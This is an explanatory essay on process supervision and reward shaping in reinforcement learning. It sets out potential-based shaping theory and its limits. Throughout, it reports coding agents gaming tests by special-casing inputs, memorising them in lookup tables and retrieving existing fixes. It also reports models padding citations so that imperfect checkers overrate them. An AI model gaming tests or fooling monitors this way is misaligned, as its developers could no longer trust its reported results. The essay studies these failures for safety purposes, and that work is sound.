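# Should process supervision for safety leave the outcome-optimal policy unchanged?

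## Step rewards, outcome rewards and the two aims they serve

Process supervision trains an AI system by rewarding the intermediate steps of its work, as judged by people or automatic checkers, with or without a further reward for the result. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards whatever earned more. Since before language models existed, engineers have added step rewards to help robots and game-playing programs learn tasks in which success is rare. The usual advice there is that the extra rewards should not change which behaviour counts as best. People who work on AI safety often want step rewards to change it, because they suspect that the behaviour with the best measured results is the wrong one.

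The conflict can arise when training a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code. Suppose a developer wants the agent to repair a bug and gives it a reward of 1 when the project's tests pass and 0 when they fail. The agent can repair the bug, or it can special-case the tests by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. If the bug is hard, honest repairs often fail, and special-casing may pass more often. If it does, special-casing is the best behaviour as measured by the developer's reward.

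The developer might now add a small reward for each sensible debugging step, such as reproducing the fault or finding the line that causes it. If this step reward provably cannot change which behaviour is best, special-casing stays best. If it can, repair may become the best behaviour, but so may something nobody intended, such as repeatedly reproducing the same fault and never fixing it.

Coding agents do take such shortcuts. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests that the agents could run while they worked and hidden tests that combined the same features in realistic ways. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden ones varied widely. One "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs, though most failures were less blatant. Zhao and colleagues count the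 whole difference between the two pass rates as gaming, but some of it probably comes from agents that tried to build the program properly and could not make its parts work together.

Whether a particular shortcut helps an agent pass the tests depends on the environment. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviews training runs of a coding agent, 59.99% of which passed. The pass rate was 72.34% for runs in which the agent retrieved an existing solution, but only 51.62% for runs in which it overfitted to the visible tests. Alibaba's Qwen Team had already closed several known leaks in these environments. The agent may also have overfitted mainly on bugs it could not repair, in which case the low figure does not show that overfitting reduced its chance of passing.

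### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a sequence of steps. At each step the system is in a *state*, which includes whatever matters about the situation. It takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number, often zero) and moves to a new state. Training adjusts the system's *policy*, which gives the probability of choosing each action in every state.

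To compare policies one has to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The sum is the *return*:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at $r_3$ adds 0.729 to the return. With $\gamma = 1$ all rewards count equally, and with $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. The discount factor is therefore one way to set the *optimisation horizon*, the number of future steps whose rewards count when training reinforces an action.

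The *value* of a policy is the return it earns on average, over chance in both the environment and the policy's own choices. The value of a state under a given policy is the average return from that state onwards. An *optimal policy* is one whose value no other policy exceeds, and several policies can tie. Optimality is relative to a reward, so changing the reward can make a different policy optimal even if the rest of the task stays the same. An *outcome-optimal policy* is one that is optimal for the outcome reward as measured, whether or not the developer would approve of how it earns that reward.

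These terms carry over to language models with little adjustment. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes the state as the prompt plus all the text so far, and an action as the next token, which is a word or part of one. The new state is the old text with that token added. There is no discounting, and every token earns zero except the last, which earns the score of the whole response. If that score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a half-written answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

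Researchers also divide the text into larger units. *TDRM* (2025), a method for training reward models, treats each new sentence as one action. *CPGD* (2025) describes a formulation in which the entire response is a single action that ends the episode. This choice affects process supervision because a response treated as one action has no intermediate states to which a step reward could attach. For a coding agent, the natural step is a command or an edit, and the state also includes the command's output.

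### Rewards for results and rewards for steps

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. A solution to a mathematics problem might earn 1 if its last line matches the known answer, even if two errors in the working cancelled out. A *step reward* is given for an intermediate step. A solver might earn a point for rearranging an equation correctly, whatever it writes afterwards. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) drew this contrast for chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

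A model in training writes far more steps than people can read, so developers train a second model, called a *process reward model*, to judge them. It takes the problem and a partial solution and returns a score for the latest step, commonly between 0 and 1. If a solution runs "3x + 6 = 21, so 3x = 27", a good process reward model gives the second equation a low score before the solution reaches a final answer.

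*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes several sources of training labels. In some datasets, people marked each step by hand. Some pipelines use formal proof tools or tree searches to locate errors automatically, and other methods derive step labels only from whether the final answer is correct. Some of the resulting models score a step directly, while others write a critique of it first.

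Where the labels come from has a bearing on what the step reward can correct. A label that estimates whether a step leads to a passing result will favour a trick that passes, so any flaw in the outcome measure travels down into the steps. A person who marks the same step on its merits can mark the trick down. (That person can also be wrong, or easy to impress.)

Process reward models have two main uses. Developers can generate many answers with a finished model and keep the one whose steps score highest, which leaves the model's policy unchanged. They can also use the scores as rewards in training, which shifts the policy towards behaviour that earns more combined step and outcome reward. Only this second use raises the question of which policy is optimal.

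### Reward hacking

The developer of the coding agent fears *reward hacking*. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which proposes short-horizon training on an overseer's approval, defines it as getting a high reward in a way that the system's designer would not want if they understood it. In the standard example, a boat in a racing game learned to circle and collect power-ups instead of following the track.

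Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) defined the idea mathematically in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward that training actually uses. The pair is hackable if some policy has a higher value than another under the proxy but a lower value under the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who cares equally about all three. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom equally and leaves out the kitchen, no such reversal can occur.

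That second proxy is safe only because the robot in the example either cleans a room or does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies may also choose at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. They acknowledge that unhackability is a demanding standard, since a single pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order is enough to fail it.

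*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below that of some baseline policy. A coding agent that special-cases a few tests but repairs more bugs than it did before training would not meet this definition, though it would meet that of Farquhar and colleagues, which fits most discussion of safety. However, their definition depends on a judgement about what designers would think, which nobody can compute.

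### Two aims

The older aim of step rewards is to reach the same best policy sooner. A coding agent that passes the tests once in a thousand attempts learns almost nothing from the other 999, but rewards along the way can indicate which early moves are promising. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a system for training robot arms, requires that the optimal policy under its step rewards be the same as under a plain reward of 1 for finishing the task. The step signal in *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools, is likewise meant to change how quickly credit reaches the right actions without changing the optimal policy.

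Both rely on a 1999 theorem about *potential-based shaping*, in which the step reward is the discounted score of the next state minus the score of the present one. Such a reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called *policy invariance*. This guarantee covers only part of the aim. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a badly chosen scoring of states can slow learning arbitrarily, even though the optimum doesn't change. *TACO* uses the theorem to argue that the approach is sound, but claims no exact guarantee because its practical training procedure departs from the theorem's conditions.

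Developers who only want faster learning can also change the optimal policy without noticing. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 rewarded heuristics for good driving as well as its results. One penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver nearby. Such a reward may speed up learning, and the designer may take this as success even though the policy that scores best now drives worse. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) adds that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which course of action scores best, and that a bonus given at every step can favour delaying the end of the task.

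The newer aim is to deliberately change which policy is optimal. Ought, a research organisation, argued in 2022 that developers should supervise process because outcome measures are often unavailable and, where they exist, capable systems will eventually game them. The Qwen coding agent's team, for example, added a monitor that inspected the full record of each run for behaviour such as searching for the original fix, and penalised the agent for it. Across three benchmarks, the agent passed the tests without triggering the monitor in 60.53% of runs, against 40.22% for an unmonitored baseline. It passed but triggered the monitor in 0.56% of runs, against 28.57% for the baseline.

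The two shares add up to the plain pass rate, which was 68.79% without the monitor and 61.09% with it. The monitored agent therefore did worse on the measured outcome reward, and a developer who cared only about passing tests would call the monitor harmful. The improvement in clean passes also calls for some caution, because the monitor itself classifies passes as clean, so any shortcut it misses counts as an honest repair.

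A developer who adds step rewards to speed up learning trusts the outcome reward and wants the policy it favours, while one who adds them to make a different policy best does not trust it, at least for the behaviour in question. Some proposals claim the benefits of both aims. In 2023, OpenAI presented process supervision as giving both more correct answers and reasoning that people endorse. Those goals may seldom conflict in mathematics, because sound steps are usually the surest way to a right answer, but they can conflict for an agent that can pass tests by memorising them.

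### Three possible answers

One view is that a step reward must leave the optimal policy unchanged. This is appealing because a mistake in the step reward then cannot make a bad policy optimal unless the outcome reward already did. But for the coding agent, the rule keeps special-casing optimal, just as it would keep repair optimal. The rule also covers only optimal policies, which training rarely reaches, so two rewards with the same optimum can still produce quite different agents.

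A more permissive answer is to let the step reward choose only among outcome-optimal policies, which makes it a *tie-breaking reward*. If repair and special-casing pass the tests equally often, they earn the same outcome reward, and a reward for sound debugging can break the tie in favour of repair. Skalse and colleagues define a stricter condition, which they call a refinement, where the new reward may separate policies that used to tie but must preserve every strict preference, including those among poor policies. A tie-breaking reward only has to ensure that the policies it makes optimal were already outcome-optimal. It cannot make repair optimal once special-casing passes slightly more often, because the two no longer tie.

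The remaining option is to change the objective so that a policy with a lower outcome score becomes optimal. Only this can make repair the best policy when special-casing passes more often. However, the proof that tied the optimum to the outcome reward then no longer applies, so much depends on whoever or whatever judges the steps. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan, 2026) tested how such judges hold up in a setting where the right verdict could be computed exactly. The researchers trained models that made decisions under explicit authorisation rules and cited their reasons, using deliberately imperfect checkers of those reasons. When the checker judged whether the cited reasons were sufficient, models learned to pad their citations. The checker's score ended at 0.940 while the true faithfulness of the reasons fell from 0.731 to 0.667, so the decline could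 not be detected from the high score. The size of the fall is uncertain because the test covered only 96 episodes.

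## The bicycle that rode in circles and the theorem of 1999

### A reward for progress

The best-known case of a step reward accidentally changing the optimal policy involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent still learning to balance will hardly ever reach a distant goal by chance, so they rewarded it for driving towards the goal. They did not punish it for driving away, and in their first experiments the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

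Circling was a good way to earn this reward. The bicycle spends about half of each lap approaching the goal, which earns reward, and the other half moving away, which carries no penalty. The agent can repeat the lap for as long as the bicycle stays upright, whereas riding straight to the goal earns the progress reward over that distance only once.

Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short road of four positions followed by the goal. Each move earns −1, except the last move into the goal, which earns 100. Going forward one position and back earns −2, so the best policy is to ride straight to the goal. If the designer adds 3 to the reward for every forward move, going forward earns 2 and going back earns −1, a net gain of 1 per round trip. With no discount, an agent that shuttles back and forth forever will earn more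 than one that reaches the goal.

The remedy is to subtract as much reward for moving backward as the designer adds for moving forward. If each backward move also loses 3, a forward move gives a net reward of 2 and a backward move gives −4. The round trip then totals −2, as it did before the designer changed the reward.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the step reward

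$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The designer may choose the potentials freely. For the bicycle, an obvious choice is minus the distance to the goal in metres. With no discount, ten metres of progress then earn 10, ten metres of retreat cost 10, and a full circle earns nothing.

A common practice in robotics is instead to give the agent $\Phi(s)$ itself as a reward at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two methods on a walking humanoid robot and describes the difference as rewarding the present level of $\Phi$ versus rewarding an improvement in it. A robot rewarded for the level can keep collecting reward by staying in a state where $\Phi$ is high.

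Ng and colleagues proved that a potential-based step reward leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was, whatever the environment. The shortest proof adds up the rewards along a single run. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for runs that end. Suppose the agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and earns the original rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{N-1}$. Its return with the step rewards included is

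$$G' = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big( r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \big)$$

The original rewards add up to the original return $G$, so one can separate them from the potentials:

$$G' = G + \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^{t+1}\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t)$$

Written out, the two sums are

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\,\Phi(s_2) + \dots + \gamma^{N-1}\,\Phi(s_{N-1}) + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N)$$

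$$\Phi(s_0) + \gamma\,\Phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\,\Phi(s_2) + \dots + \gamma^{N-1}\,\Phi(s_{N-1})$$

Every state between the first and the last appears in both sums with the same discount, so it cancels. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, because it collapses to its two ends:

$$G' = G + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final potential is zero, then $G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$. The same holds for a run that never ends, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because discounting then shrinks $\gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N)$ towards zero. The agent cannot influence the remaining term, because it depends only on the starting state.

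Averaging over runs gives a result about whole policies, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state as part of a lemma. If $J(\pi)$ is the value of a policy $\pi$ under the original reward and $J'(\pi)$ is its value with shaping, then

$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$ is the average potential of the starting state. Every policy's value shifts by the same constant. Shaping therefore preserves the entire ranking of policies, including the bad ones, and even the distances between them. A policy that fell 0.05 short of the optimum still falls 0.05 short.

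This is more than policy invariance requires. It also meets the strict standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, which counts a pair of rewards as unhackable if both rank all policies identically. So potential-based shaping can't introduce a new way to hack the reward, nor can it remove an existing one, since a trick that outranked honest work before shaping still outranks it afterwards.

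The cancellation also works from any later state onwards. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following some policy after that. Shaping lowers $Q(s,a)$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, for every action available in that state, so the best action doesn't change.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which is easy to overstate. Take any step reward that is not potential-based. There is some environment, with some original reward, in which adding it makes a worse policy optimal. The potential-based form is therefore the only kind of step reward that a designer can add without knowing anything about the environment and still be sure of the optimum. (One can also multiply all the original rewards by a positive constant, which changes no ranking.)

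A step reward that isn't potential-based can still leave the optimum unchanged in a particular environment. Suppose the coding agent's repairs pass the tests with probability 0.8 and special-casing always passes. The developer adds a bonus of 0.1 for attempting a repair and never subtracts it later. The bonus isn't potential-based, but special-casing remains optimal because repair now earns 0.9 on average and special-casing earns 1.0. On an easier bug, where repairs pass with probability 0.95, the same bonus raises repair to 1.05 and makes it optimal. Whether the bonus changes the optimum therefore depends on the gap between the two pass rates, which the developer may not know.

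For a single known environment, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to a reward preserve the set of optimal policies. Write $R_2$ for the changed reward. There must be a function $\Psi$ of states, which acts as the new optimal value function, such that for every state $s$ and action $a$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \leq \Psi(s)$$

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal under the original reward. The optimal actions must all attain the full value of the state, and every other action must fall short of it by some amount, however small. The bonus of 0.1 passes this test on the hard bug, where the starting state is worth 1.0 and repair attains 0.9.

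This class is much wider than potential-based shaping but less useful to a designer. Checking the condition requires knowing how the environment responds to each action and which actions are already optimal, and finding the optimal actions is usually the point of training. The condition also preserves only which policies are optimal, so the ranking of the others may change.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards can have the same average value for every action in one environment, yet differ by any amount in another for actions whose consequences change. A developer who had verified in a test environment that a step reward was harmless would therefore have to check it again elsewhere, unless the reward was potential-based.

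### The coding agent with potentials

The coding example shows how little the size of the potentials matters. Suppose the agent chooses once between starting a repair and special-casing the tests, and rewards are not discounted. The developer dislikes special-casing and gives the repair state a potential of +5 and the special-casing state −5. The start and end have a potential of 0.

| | Repair | Special-casing |
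|---|---|---|
| Step reward for the choice | +5 | −5 |
| Average outcome reward | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Step reward for reaching the end | −5 | +5 |
| Total | 0.8 | 1.0 |

An agent that chooses repair gains 5 at once and loses 5 at the end, whether or not the tests pass. The totals are the same as they would be with no step rewards at all. A potential of +5,000 for repair would do no better, because the agent would have to pay that back too. (An agent trained to look only one step ahead would never take the repayment into account, which matters for the short-horizon training in MONA.)

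Now suppose the developer's code doesn't reset the potential at the end, so the final state keeps the potential of the state before it. The last step reward is then 0 in both columns. Repair earns 5.8 and special-casing earns −4, so the guarantee no longer holds. The mistake happens to favour the behaviour the developer wanted. If the potentials had been reversed, repair would have earned −4.2 and special-casing 6, giving the agent a far stronger incentive to cheat than it started with. In both cases the step reward changes the objective, by an amount that depends on numbers the developer chose on the assumption that they would cancel.

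Grześ gives a similar counterexample with two possible endings. The good ending has an original reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the bad one has no original reward and a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts from a state with zero potential, shaping makes the good ending worth $100 + 10\gamma$ and the bad one $1000\gamma$. The agent should then prefer the bad ending whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, as nearly every discount factor used in practice does.

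The reason is the term $\gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N)$ in the proof. The agent can't choose where a run starts, but it can often choose where it ends, so a term that varies with the final state can affect which policy is best. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the step reward to zero on the final move, but he later pointed out that this only moves the problem to the states just before the end, whose potentials no longer cancel. His solution is to set the *potential* of the final state to zero, so that the last move cancels whatever potential the agent has accumulated.

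If a task has only one possible ending and no discount, the leftover is the same for every policy that reaches that ending, so it does no harm. This is why the goal in Klassen's road can have a potential of 9. Most practical tasks, however, have many endings. If a time limit cuts off a run, the agent's current state becomes the final one, and its potential has to count as zero in that run. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it.

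Discounting makes an error here less serious in long runs. With a discount factor of 0.99, the leftover after 500 steps is less than 1% of the final potential. Without discounting, which is how language-model training is usually described, the leftover counts in full however long the run is.

### Shaping as a choice of initial values

If potential-based shaping changes no policy's rank, one may wonder how it can help an agent to learn. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), answered this for *Q-learning*, a method in which the agent keeps a table with an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. After every step, it moves one estimate a little towards what it has just experienced:

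$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

Wiewiora compared two agents. One receives potential-based step rewards. The other receives none, but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to each of its estimates for state $s$. Suppose both have the same experiences. For the first agent, the step reward adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the bracket. For the second, every estimate in the next state is higher by $\Phi(s')$, so the maximum is too, which adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$. Its old estimate, which the formula subtracts, is higher by $\Phi(s)$. The brackets are therefore equal, and both agents make the same update at every step.

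Their tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$ in each state, which is the same for every action there. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on how the estimates within a state compare with one another. Examples are taking the action with the highest estimate, either always or with occasional random exceptions. Under any such rule, the two agents are equally likely to take each action.

A potential is therefore equivalent to an initial guess about how good each state is, which experience then corrects. Grześ notes that Q-learning converges to the correct values from any initial ones if the learning rate falls appropriately. The agent also has to keep trying every action. The guess can still greatly affect how long learning takes. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that when an agent has to find a goal, initial values that are too low can make the time to find it grow exponentially with the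 number of states and actions. In environments without chance, optimistic initial values reduce this to polynomial time.

Wiewiora's proof covers learners that store their values in a table, and he says the result extends to several related methods. He left continuous states as an open question. Developers usually train language models by adjusting the probabilities of actions directly, so for them the equivalence is only a helpful analogy.

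The equivalence also suggests what a good potential looks like. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent had to cross a grid from one corner to the opposite corner. Each step gave a reward of −1, and each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. As a potential, they used minus the number of squares left, divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the total reward still to come. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential also depended on how many it had collected. They report that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time.

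According to Klassen's slides, the ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, since the agent would then have nothing left to learn about values. In the coding example, the start and the special-casing state are each worth 1.0 and the repair state is worth 0.8. With these values as potentials, the agent immediately loses 0.2 if it chooses repair and nothing if it chooses special-casing. The ideal potential therefore steers the agent towards special-casing from the first step. A process reward model trained to predict whether the tests will pass would approximate this potential.

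### Training that stops before the optimum

Because training rarely reaches the optimum, shaping can still affect which policy an agent has when training stops. That is why people use it to speed up learning. So perhaps a developer could give repair a potential of +5 and stop training while the agent still prefers repair.

We can estimate how long this would last in the coding example. With potentials of +5 and −5, a Q-learning agent whose learning rate is 0.1 and whose estimates all start at zero behaves as if it had started with a value of 5 for the repair state and −5 for the special-casing state, so it soon comes to prefer repair. But each time it tries special-casing, the tests pass and its estimate for special-casing moves towards 1.0. That estimate overtakes the 0.8 that repair earns on average after about 50 tries, compared with about 30 without shaping. If the agent tries special-casing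 in one episode out of 20, it will go on preferring repair for roughly 1,000 episodes.

The effect is real, but the theorem doesn't guarantee its length or even its direction. The agent still has an incentive of 0.2 to special-case, and further optimisation should tend to make it do so. A developer who relied on the delay would be counting on the agent to explore little or learn slowly, and would have less protection as training improved.

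The effect may not always fade. If the agent stops trying special-casing altogether, its low estimate never recovers, and it keeps repairing bugs indefinitely. Something similar could happen to a language model, which learns from text it generates. Once the probability of special-casing is close to zero, the model may produce no examples of it for training to reinforce. This might be useful in practice, but the developer would have to confirm it by experiment. Further training on new tasks could also bring special-casing back.

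Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies, not just which one is best, because practical algorithms may not find the best one. Potential-based shaping does preserve the ranking, so a policy that scores better with shaping also scores better on the outcome reward alone. But preserving the ranking doesn't determine which policy the agent will have reached when training stops. The shaping terms may also not cancel exactly in practice, for example under the group-normalised training now common for language models, which rescales rewards by comparing several answers to the same prompt.

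### Turning arbitrary advice into invariant shaping

Potentials are an awkward way to give advice. An experienced programmer can often say that a command is sensible in some situation, but would struggle to score every situation so that the differences between scores express that advice. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) looked for a method that would accept any reward function as advice, leave the optimal policy unchanged, and speed up learning when the advice was good.

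Harutyunyan and colleagues had proposed such a method in 2015. Their agent receives an expert's rewards for particular actions, learns a potential from them during training, and earns a step reward equal to the discounted change in that potential. The potential depends on both the state and the action, so it can favour one action over another in the same state. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the method was policy-invariant as long as the potential started at zero.

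Behboudian and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. Adding up the step rewards from a state the agent reaches at time $t$ leaves the potential at time $t$ after cancellation, not the initial potential of zero. By then the potential differs between actions, so it shifts their values by different amounts and can change which action looks best.

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a two-by-two grid, where the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and a bad expert gave it 1 for each move away from the goal. An agent using the 2015 method failed to learn the optimal policy, even when they raised its initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.5. Earlier experiments had not revealed this because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method by adding the current potential back whenever the agent chose an action. The corrected agent found the optimal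 policy despite the bad advice, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns one set of values from the original reward and a separate set from the advice, and combines the two when choosing an action. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a fixed number of episodes. Good advice made learning faster in a larger grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. In the small grid, the agent found the optimal policy even with the bad expert.

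These results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Behboudian and colleagues chose the schedule to suit the quality of the advice. In the small grid, the bad advice faded over 5 episodes and the good advice over 50. Someone who doesn't know in advance whether the advice is good can't make that choice. The method is also invariant only because the advice fades to zero. If an expert advised the coding agent to repair bugs honestly, the agent would give that advice full weight at first and none by the end, when it would choose by the outcome reward alone.

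### Two meanings of "safe"

Researchers who study shaping often call a step reward "safe" when it is policy-invariant. Grześ aims to clarify when reward shaping is safe, meaning that the agent should end up with a policy equivalent to the one it would have learned without shaping. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) writes that established theory guarantees safety for fixed potentials because they preserve optimal policies. Knox and colleagues use the word this way in their review of rewards for autonomous driving, where a reader could easily think it means that the car drives safely.

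The two meanings of "safe" coincide only if the outcome reward already favours safe behaviour. Suppose a driving reward favours early arrival and penalises collisions too lightly, so that the optimal policy is to follow other cars dangerously closely. Potential-based shaping is "safe" in the sense that it leaves that policy optimal. A penalty for following too closely could make the car safer, but it would count as "unsafe" shaping because it changes the optimal policy.

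## Step rewards for mathematical reasoning, where the answer can be checked

The case for step rewards that leave the outcome-optimal policy unchanged is strongest in mathematics. When a program checks the final answer, a model has few ways to pass reliably without solving the problem. The outcome-optimal policy is then close to the one the developer wants, so step rewards only have to help the model find it.

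A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so the outcome-optimal policy is not exactly the one the developer wants. A model might work out a few small cases, notice a pattern and state the general result without justifying it. If the pattern holds, the model gets the same outcome reward as it would for a proof.

### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares language models trained with feedback on final answers or on individual steps, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It reports how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step. Outcome feedback alone gave similar final-answer error rates to step feedback and needed less labelling. Getting the steps right as well required step feedback, or a learned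 reward model that imitated it. The best results cut final-answer errors from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and reasoning errors among correct answers from 14.0% to 3.4%.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) studied harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a model. The researchers trained a process reward model on these labels and a second reward model only on whether final answers were correct. For each of 500 test problems, a generator wrote 1,860 solutions and each reward model picked one. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-trained model and 69.6% for a majority vote.

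Based on these results, OpenAI claimed that process supervision produces both better answers and reasoning that people endorse. It called this a negative "alignment tax", meaning that the safer method improved performance when one might have expected it to do worse. OpenAI also cautioned in its announcement that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

The evidence is stronger for better answers, which the researchers measured, than for better reasoning. The announcement's claim about reasoning is an inference from people's approval of the kind of step that earns reward. The comparison also involved choosing among finished solutions, so it doesn't show what a model would learn if training rewarded it for high step scores. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions, which is somewhat reassuring because a larger pool also contains more wrong solutions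 that might fool it.

### Step rewards computed from outcomes

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so it matters whether developers need the labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, under standard assumptions about how well the training data covers the relevant behaviour. They suggest that the advantage of process supervision in experiments probably comes from limitations of current algorithms. If so, better algorithms could weaken the case for using step labels to get more correct answers, though not the case for using them to get reasoning that people endorse.

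Jia and colleagues also prove that, given a verifier or the ability to complete partial solutions, any policy's *advantage function* can serve as an optimal process reward model. The advantage of an action is the difference between the value of taking it and the value of the state beforehand:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose a model completes a half-written solution correctly in 6 out of 10 attempts. After it adds one more line, 9 out of 10 attempts succeed, so the line has an estimated advantage of 0.3. A line that reduced the success rate to 1 in 10 would have an estimated advantage of −0.5.

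Adding up the advantages along a whole solution shows why any policy will do. Writing a step simply extends the text, so the value of taking the step equals the value of the next state, $V(s_{t+1})$. For the last step, it is the outcome reward $r$. The sum is therefore

$$[V(s_1) - V(s_0)] + [V(s_2) - V(s_1)] + \dots + [r - V(s_{N-1})] = r - V(s_0)$$

Every solution to the problem loses the same constant, $V(s_0)$, so the ranking doesn't change. This is the 1999 theorem with the policy's value function as the potential.

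Such a step reward comes entirely from outcomes, with no separate judgement about whether a step is sound, honest or safe. It would therefore steer the coding agent towards special-casing, just as the ideal potential did. In mathematics, relying on outcomes is usually acceptable because the developer trusts the answer check.

The cancellation also requires both values in each difference to come from the same function of states. If a neural network predicts the advantage of each step separately, its errors may not cancel, and a model in training can learn to produce steps that the network overrates.

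### Scoring a tool call before and after

*TACO* uses differences of this kind to train models that answer questions about images, including mathematical diagrams. The model reasons about a question, writes code that may crop or enlarge part of the image, and then reasons about the result. Training interrupts the model to ask for a short answer just before the tool call and again after it has considered the output. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no valid answer 0. The reward for the tool call is the second score minus the first, so a crop that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 2, and one that leaves the score unchanged earns 0.

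If the potential of a state is the score of the answer the model would give there, this reward is a difference of potentials with no discount. *TACO* calls its appeal to the theorem a "soundness argument" and not an end-to-end guarantee, partly because the training procedure rescales the rewards across a group of responses and applies them to whole responses instead of single steps, and partly because the short answers only approximate the value of a state. The second reason is less serious, since the theorem allows any potential, however inaccurate. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the potential may even change during training, as long as final states always have zero potential.

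The design also departs from the theorem by rewarding the change across the tool call but not the change between reading the question and making the call, and by subtracting nothing at the end. A model that has the right answer both before and after the tool call receives 0 for the call, while one that has it only afterwards receives 2. With an exact potential, their totals would be the same. In principle, the reward therefore slightly favours delaying the right answer until after the call.

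This incentive may be too weak to matter. The tool reward has a weight of 0.15, compared with 1 for the final answer, and a separate rule withholds credit for unnecessary calls. The model's responses became about 11% shorter during training, which suggests that it did not learn to stall. Its accuracy averaged 68.1% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best comparable agent.

### What group averaging does to a potential

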